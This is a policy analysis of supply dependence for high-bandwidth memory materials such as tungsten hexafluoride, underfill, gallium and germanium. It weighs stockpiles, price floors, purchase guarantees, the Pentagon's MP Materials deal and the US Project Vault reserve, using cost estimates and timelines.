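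In April the two companies warned Samsung and other Korean customers that supplies might fail. According to industry reports in June, both were expected to stop production permanently from July. Besides the controls, a fire in August 2025 had also reduced Kanto Denka's output. The two companies made 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes a year, about a quarter of world output, and specialised in grades at least 99.9999% pure.

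By June, the Chinese price of the 99.999% pure gas had more than tripled in a year, to about $250 a kilogram. Memory makers can afford that. At this price, the world's annual use of 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes would cost $2.0 to $2.3 billion, and one company's memory business can earn far more than that in a quarter. Getting enough gas is the harder problem, because a new supplier needs up to two years to build a plant and qualify its gas.

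Tungsten makes up 62% of the gas by weight, so the world's gas makers need 5,000 to 5,600 tonnes of the metal a year. Mines outside China produce roughly three times as much. In principle, chipmakers could secure enough by outbidding the makers of drill bits and cutting tools. But gas makers need very pure tungsten powder, and China dominates both tungsten mining and refining. A secure supply therefore requires paying for a powder plant outside China as well as a mine.

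Meanwhile, Chinese companies are taking over production of the finished gas. They can make around 4,500 tonnes a year, nearly half of world capacity. If the two Japanese companies have closed, China's share rises to about two-thirds. One Chinese producer, CSSC Sci-Tech, supplies TSMC and Samsung, so it has passed the qualification that keeps most newcomers out. As with yttrium coatings, a control on the raw material weakens foreign processors, and their customers move to Chinese ones.

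South Korea still has its own gas producers, SK Specialty and Foosung, which raised prices by 70% to 90% in the spring. They also depend on Chinese tungsten powder, but Beijing's special restrictions apply to Japan, so the Korean producers' position depends on Seoul's relations with Beijing. Memory makers can also replace tungsten with molybdenum in some of the wiring, though they would have to qualify a new process. Miners in Chile, Peru and the United States produce plenty of molybdenum, but China has restricted exports of molybdenum powder to Japan as well.

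### China, Japan or single companies?

A few Japanese companies have the strongest position in most of the finished chemicals in HBM, and one of them, Namics, may have more power over SK hynix than any government does. Namics, a family-owned company in Niigata, supplies almost all the underfill for SK hynix's stacks, and SK hynix has few alternatives because it developed its bonding process around this material. TrendForce cites a Korean report that an exclusive agreement between the two companies was close to expiring in January 2026. Namics is unlikely to cut off supplies deliberately because it would lose a very large customer. A fire or an earthquake at a Namics plant is the more realistic danger, and SK hynix can prepare for it by stockpiling underfill or paying for a second plant.

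The Japanese government can turn its companies' position into political leverage through export licences, as it did in 2019. Using them against South Korea again would be costly, since Japan's hydrogen fluoride exporters never recovered their Korean sales. China is a likelier target. In December 2025, a few weeks after the quarrel over Taiwan began, Taiwan's *Commercial Times* reported rumours that Tokyo had tightened photoresist exports to China (TrendForce, *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports*, 2025). Japan has more than 70% of the world photoresist market, and Chinese factories would struggle to replace its supply. The rumour remains unconfirmed, but photoresist is Japan's strongest leverage against China's controls on tungsten and yttrium.

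China's leverage over high-bandwidth memory is growing and is strongest in tungsten. Its leverage through fluorspar is mostly potential, because other countries also mine the mineral and China has kept supplying hydrogen fluoride to South Korea. A Chinese cut-off would first hurt the Korean chemical makers that grew after 2019, because the Japanese makers of photoresist and underfill need hardly any Chinese minerals.

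Hybrid bonding will eventually change which suppliers have leverage, because it joins copper directly to copper and needs no solder bumps or underfill. Hsu expects all three memory makers to use it for stacks of more than 20 layers. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix May Stick With MR-MUF for HBM4 16-High* (2026), SK hynix plans to keep its present method for stacks of up to 16 layers through HBM4E, the next version. Namics should therefore keep its position for at least another product generation. Hybrid bonding also requires much flatter surfaces, which makes polishing harder and the choice of slurry more important. South Korea still imports more than 90% of its polishing slurry.

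## What would lower dependence cost, and how long would it take?

A buyer can weaken a supplier's leverage by storing material, finding other suppliers or using less. The formula for how long Japan's reserve would last combines these measures, and it works equally well in tonnes and months:

months of cover = 12 × S ÷ (D × (1 − c) − R)

S is the stock in tonnes, D is yearly demand, c is the share of demand that users can drop, and R is yearly supply from elsewhere. The denominator is the yearly gap the stock has to fill. If the gap is zero or less, the cut-off causes no shortage.

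### How the measures work together

As an illustration with invented figures, take a country that uses 300 tonnes of a metal a year and has 75 tonnes in storage.

| Supply from elsewhere, tonnes a year | Demand dropped | Yearly gap, tonnes | Months of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 280 | 3.2 |
| 170 | None | 130 | 6.9 |
| 170 | 20% | 70 | 12.9 |

Finding 150 tonnes of new supply roughly doubles the cover. Cutting demand by 60 tonnes then nearly doubles it again, because the gap is already smaller. One more tonne of yearly supply adds about eight hours of cover when the gap is 280 tonnes, nearly six days when it is 70 tonnes, and ten months when it is 10 tonnes. A government that judges its first project by the cover it adds will therefore be disappointed, even though later projects would add much less without it.

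The formula can also give the stockpile a country needs while it waits for a new plant. If the plant takes two years, this country needs 560 tonnes with its original suppliers, or 260 tonnes with the extra 150 tonnes a year. If it can also cut its demand by a fifth, it needs 140 tonnes.

An average across several elements can be misleading. Suppose the same country also uses 2,700 tonnes a year of a light rare earth, stores 675 tonnes and can get 2,000 tonnes a year from elsewhere. Its stock of the light element would last 11.6 months. Adding the two elements together gives 9.2 months, but a factory that needs both would stop after 3.2 months, when the other element runs out.

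Japan's gallium supply is a more realistic case. Japan has imported about 97 tonnes a year, 55 of them from China. A reserve of 60 days of imports, or 16 tonnes, would cover the loss of Chinese supply for 3.5 months. The contracts with METLEN in Greece and ERG in Kazakhstan, at their maximum of 23 tonnes a year, would extend this to 6 months. Another 32 tonnes a year from Wagerup would eliminate the shortage. The 60 days are an assumption, because METI keeps the size of the reserve secret. These estimates are also optimistic, because some of Japan's other suppliers refine Chinese gallium and would run short themselves.

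Stocks usually run out sooner than the formula predicts. It assumes that supply from elsewhere stays constant, but factory scrap dwindles once fresh metal stops arriving. It also assumes that companies share their stocks, but a company with two months of material will stop production while a competitor with a year's worth carries on.

### The price of a year's stock

Gallium and germanium are cheap to stockpile because the quantities are small. Schnebele puts American gallium consumption at 19 tonnes in 2025. The last published estimate for germanium, in Tolcin, is 30 tonnes in 2021.

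| One year of American use | Tonnes | Cost at 2025 average prices | Cost at the higher recent prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 19 | $11 million | $57 million |
| Germanium | 30 | $123 million | $161 million |
| Both | 49 | $134 million | $218 million |

The last column uses prices of $3,000 a kilogram for gallium (September 2026) and $5,380 for germanium (October 2025). Germanium has probably become more expensive in Europe since then, because its Chinese price more than doubled in 2026. A larger reserve would cost nearly $700 million. It would hold the 166 tonnes of gallium that the United States, Europe and Japan need in a year and the 35 tonnes of germanium that China used to export.

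Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2026, according to figures that Fortune published in October. The American stock would cost about 0.03% of that, and the larger reserve about 0.09%, so cost is a poor reason not to have a stockpile. The comparison does make a stockpile look slightly better value than it is, because metal ingots protect only companies that can turn them into wafers, fibre or germane gas.

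Buying the gallium without driving up its price is harder. If the three markets bought a year's worth of gallium over three years, they would take a third of each year's supply. With the Geological Survey's demand elasticity of −0.53, the price would roughly double, to more than $6,000 a kilogram, and the gallium alone would cost about $1 billion. If only the United States did this, the price would rise by about 8%. Both estimates assume that China exports no extra gallium.

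American companies can buy some of this germanium from China while China's export ban is suspended, but MOFCOM could refuse a licence to a buyer that is obviously building a reserve. The US government's own stockpile plan for fiscal year 2025, which began two months before the ban, allowed it to sell up to 5 tonnes of germanium and buy none, according to Tolcin.

Yttrium prices show how expensive it is to delay reducing dependence on China. Japan used to buy about 1,200 tonnes of yttrium a year from China. That amount would cost about $11 million at the Chinese price and about $1.4 billion at the price elsewhere, if that much were for sale there.

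Some materials used to make high-bandwidth memory don't suit a stockpile of this kind. Photoresist spoils, and tungsten hexafluoride is a toxic gas that needs special cylinders. Factories can keep a few months' supply of these chemicals and replenish it as they use it, but a government can't leave them in a warehouse for ten years.

### Price floors and purchase guarantees

Stockpiles eventually run out, so buyers also need producers that can survive years of low prices. The Payne Institute compares several kinds of contract that governments can offer producers in its commentary on gallium and germanium.

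| Contract | How it works | Who loses if the price falls | Who loses if nobody wants the metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floor | A public body pays the producer the difference when the market price falls below an agreed level | The public body | The producer |
| Price collar | The contract price follows the market between a minimum and a maximum | The buyer, below the minimum | The buyer, for the contracted tonnes |
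| Full purchase guarantee | A public body or company buys all the output at an agreed price | The guarantor | The guarantor |
| Take-or-pay | The buyer pays for a share of the plant's capacity even if it takes no metal | The buyer | The buyer |

With a price floor, the yearly cost is simple to work out:

payment = (floor price − market price) × tonnes sold

The government pays the producer only when the market price is below the floor. A floor therefore costs nothing during a shortage and the most during a glut, when voters and finance ministries have lost interest in the metal. A long contract that the government can't cancel protects the producer against that loss of interest.

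Taxpayers usually pay for a price floor. A government could instead require manufacturers to buy a certain share from approved sources, so that their customers pay the difference. The United States is trying this with weapons. From 1 January 2027, defence contractors may no longer use Chinese rare earth magnets in American military equipment. The Aerospace Industries Association expects the industry to need exemptions because few companies outside China make such magnets in quantity, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). Such a rule can create customers for a new plant, but those customers still need another source until it opens.

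### The American deal with MP Materials

The largest American price guarantee so far went to MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine that Molycorp lost in its bankruptcy. MP's July 2025 investment agreement with the Pentagon ended its sales of rare earth concentrate, which had brought in most of its revenue for years, according to Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025). On 1 October 2025 the Pentagon began guaranteeing MP at least $110 a kilogram for NdPr, which MarketBeat calculated was 86% more than the $59 MP had received in the previous quarter.

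At a market price of $59 a kilogram, the guarantee would have cost the Pentagon $51 a kilogram, or about $200 million a year on 4,000 tonnes. The market price then rose. In November 2026, MP expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the fourth quarter at around $100 a kilogram and to receive about $8 a kilogram from the Pentagon (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). At that rate, the guarantee would cost the Pentagon about $8 million for the quarter, or $32 million a year.

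MP has since expanded quickly. It produced 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier and about half as much as Lynas. Its magnets have passed General Motors' tests, and it planned to start shipping them before the end of the year and to begin deliveries to Apple in 2027. A much larger magnet factory is due to begin commissioning in late 2028, and customers have booked all its planned capacity. Higher prices would have encouraged some of this expansion anyway, but MP stopped selling to China before prices recovered, and it could hardly have done so without the guarantee.

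Heavy rare earths have taken a little longer than planned. MP Materials aimed to commission its dysprosium and terbium plant in mid-2026 (MP Materials, 2025). The first circuits were running by November, and the company expected commercial production by the end of the year. Michael Rosenthal, the chief operating officer, warned that even a small disruption in a separation plant can cause a delay of several weeks, according to Griffin. MP will use most of the dysprosium and terbium in its own magnets, so there will probably be little for Japanese buyers. It aims to add samarium and gadolinium in the first half of 2028.

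In June 2026 the Pentagon also committed a $500 million loan to another rare earth refiner, as part of an initiative worth roughly $1 billion (Stutt, 2026, *Rare-earth refiner gets $500M loan from Pentagon to build 'Freedom Facility'*). The price floor for MP covers only neodymium and praseodymium, so it does not directly support the supply of gallium, germanium or the chemicals in memory chips.

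### Project Vault

The United States announced a new mineral reserve, Project Vault, in February 2026. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a state bank that normally finances American exports, approved a loan of up to $10 billion, the largest in its 92-year history according to Mayer Brown's *Critical Minerals Project Vault and the New US Critical Minerals Playbook* (2026). Private investors are to add about $2 billion. The government has a separate $2 billion to expand the older national defence stockpile by 2027, according to *Trump launches $12B minerals vault to cut China reliance*.

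In Project Vault, unlike JOGMEC's state-run reserve, manufacturers choose the minerals and commit to buying them. They pay a fee in advance to fix the price, plus the cost of storage and financing, according to Global Trade Review's *Critical mineral stockpile project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan*. Commodity traders, who pay to take part, find the metal. Interested manufacturers included Boeing, GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, and Western Digital, which makes hard drives.

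This design should produce a reserve that factories can use, since they specify the grade. It may also avoid a problem Tagami described, because chipmakers can order what they need without telling competitors or the public. But it relies on companies paying for insurance in calm years, which Japanese magnet makers were reluctant to do. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* adds that smaller manufacturers are often the most exposed to shortages and the least able to pay the fees.

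The reserve also has conflicting aims, according to the Center's analysis. EXIM wants it to provide emergency supplies, create a more active market outside China and pool enough orders to help new mines get loans. Traders would have to buy much of the metal from China to fill the reserve quickly, but helping new mines would mean paying more and waiting. Officials have accepted purchases from China for now, which is sensible for gallium because Chinese producers have so much to sell.

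The eligible minerals also include all 60 on the Geological Survey's critical list. A 60-day supply of copper alone would cost $4.9 billion, about 40% of the budget, though China doesn't dominate copper. A year's supply of gallium and germanium for the United States would cost less than 2%.

By late 2026 Project Vault had started spending but had not disclosed what it would store. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that the trading companies Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion in September to finding and storing minerals. In October Brett Lambert, who chairs the company running the reserve, said it would probably soon announce loans of several hundred million dollars, perhaps as much as $1 billion. According to 金融界, the first group would include more than ten manufacturers. Lambert was talking to over 70 companies. He declined to name the manufacturers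 but said the announcement might list the minerals.

Defence companies fear that the reserve will bid against them for scarce metal. EXIM rejected this and called the reserve a "shock absorber" for manufacturers. The companies' fear is reasonable for yttrium, which hardly anyone outside China can currently supply, but less so for metals that Chinese producers are still willing to export. A more immediate risk is that EXIM's legal authority will expire on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

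### Should governments buy the whole output?

Governments have also tried to coordinate through Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the supply chains for chips and AI, from minerals to finished hardware. Tagami warned in early 2026 that such initiatives would achieve little unless they led companies to act (Solís and Tagami). Pax Silica does not appear to have created any new supply so far. The most advanced gallium project its members share is Wagerup, but the American, Australian and Japanese governments agreed on its outline terms in October 2025, before the group existed.

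Tagami wants these governments to go much further for rare earths than a price floor. He thinks floors can work for battery metals such as lithium and nickel, which have many buyers and sellers, especially alongside stockpiles and purchase commitments. For heavy rare earths, where established suppliers could undercut any newcomer, he would have several governments work out in advance how many tonnes they need and choose a site for a refinery. They would then guarantee to buy all its output for a fixed period, at a price that covers its costs and the wear on its equipment. The metal would go to manufacturers and stockpiles.

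If Chinese dysprosium becomes cheap and plentiful again, magnet makers may not switch to a new supplier at any price, because switching means more testing. A refinery with a price floor would then receive nothing for its unsold metal, while a full guarantee would still protect the refinery.

Tagami doesn't class gallium as a battery metal or a rare earth, but his argument fits it well because China has idle gallium plants. It fits germanium less well because China has little germanium to spare.

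Reducing dependence on gallium would cost governments little. If they bought all 215 tonnes a year from the four funded projects at $300 a kilogram, roughly METLEN's stated cost, and resold them at the 2016 price of about $120, they would lose $39 million a year. If the real cost were $600, they would lose about $103 million. Heavy rare earths would cost more, since a new refinery has to recover the cost of the plant by selling only a few hundred tonnes.

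Oversupply is a more serious objection. A producer with a guaranteed buyer has no reason to stop when there is too much metal, and a guarantee in one country can bankrupt a plant in another country that has none. The Payne Institute estimates that alumina refineries in the G7 countries could yield 97 tonnes of gallium a year, and their zinc refineries 115 tonnes of germanium, more than three times China's net germanium exports in 2022. The germanium estimate is very rough, because it assumes the same germanium content in every zinc ore, and the institute's commentary gives Canada's existing capacity as 7 tonnes in one place and about 40 in another. But governments that guaranteed to buy everything their refineries could produce would clearly end up with germanium nobody needed. They would first have to agree on a total, as Tagami suggests, and then on who gets the metal in a shortage. India's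 decision to keep its rare earths for its own manufacturers suggests that the second agreement would be harder to keep.

A price guarantee that excludes Chinese metal may break WTO rules, which generally bar members from treating imports differently by country of origin. Governments could invoke the national security exception, but that would weaken their own complaints about China's export controls, which China has also defended on security grounds. Governments would also need to trace the metal, or a trader could buy cheap Chinese gallium, relabel it and collect the guaranteed price.

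### How long each step takes

| Step | Usual time | Current example | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying stocks | Weeks for a small amount, perhaps three years for a year's supply | Licensed Chinese sales to the United States, until at least 27 January 2027 | Japan's state reserve apparently held no rare earths ten years after 2010 |
| Gallium unit at a working alumina refinery | One to three years after the investment decision | Wagerup, decided in July 2026 | None since 2010 outside China |
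| More germanium from a working zinc smelter | About two years | Trail and Onsan, both aiming for 2028 | None |
| Qualifying a new chemical | One year in an emergency, otherwise two or more | Tungsten hexafluoride, 18 to 24 months including new capacity | South Korean hydrogen fluoride, about a year after July 2019 |
| New separation plant | Two to five years | Caremag, financed in March 2025 and due at the end of 2026 | Kuantan, first large shipments about two years after Japan's deal |
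| New mine with a separation plant | Ten years or more | Lofdal, where exploration funding began in 2020 and a decision is due by March 2027 | Lynas's first dysprosium, 15 years after the trawler collision |

The Payne Institute reports that Korea Zinc plans trial runs at Onsan in 2027 and production from the first half of 2028, at about 10 tonnes of germanium a year.

Some of these steps can overlap. METLEN has already sent gallium samples to customers, so they will finish part of their testing before the plant opens. A chemical company can't do the same if its new plant uses a different process, because its customers have to test what that plant makes. A tungsten hexafluoride plant started today would probably supply memory makers around the end of 2028.

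Construction often takes less time than deciding to build. Alcoa decided to build at Wagerup almost three years after China introduced its gallium licences, though construction may take only 12 to 18 months. Alcoa and its partners spent most of those three years on studies and on arranging the partnership and funding. Governments could have shortened this work by offering a guarantee at the start.

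Japan got its first large shipments from Lynas about two years after the 2010 stoppage. METLEN should deliver its first commercial gallium four years after China introduced export licences in 2023, although its plant is much simpler than a rare earth refinery. Lynas started with a half-built refinery, and gallium buyers had less reason to hurry because they could still get Chinese metal with a licence. Later stages should go faster for gallium. Lynas did not support itself until 2018 or produce dysprosium until 2025, whereas Wagerup could reach full output in 2029, six years after the controls.

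Suppose buyers outside China stored half of what China used to export in a year, or about 54 tonnes of gallium and 17.5 tonnes of germanium. By the formula, their gallium would last about six months if China cut off exports today, and 15 months in 2028 if METLEN and ERG were at full output. Once Wagerup was also at full output, a cut-off would cause no shortage of gallium metal, though buyers would still lack wafers from China.

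How long a germanium stock would last is much less certain. The same half-year stock would last about seven months today, because Congo already supplies a little. New output from Congo, Trail and Onsan could extend that to more than two years by the end of 2028. But if the demand for germanium in fibre grew by 36 tonnes over the same period, as the forecasts imply, and all of that growth came from buyers outside China, their stock would last less than five months.
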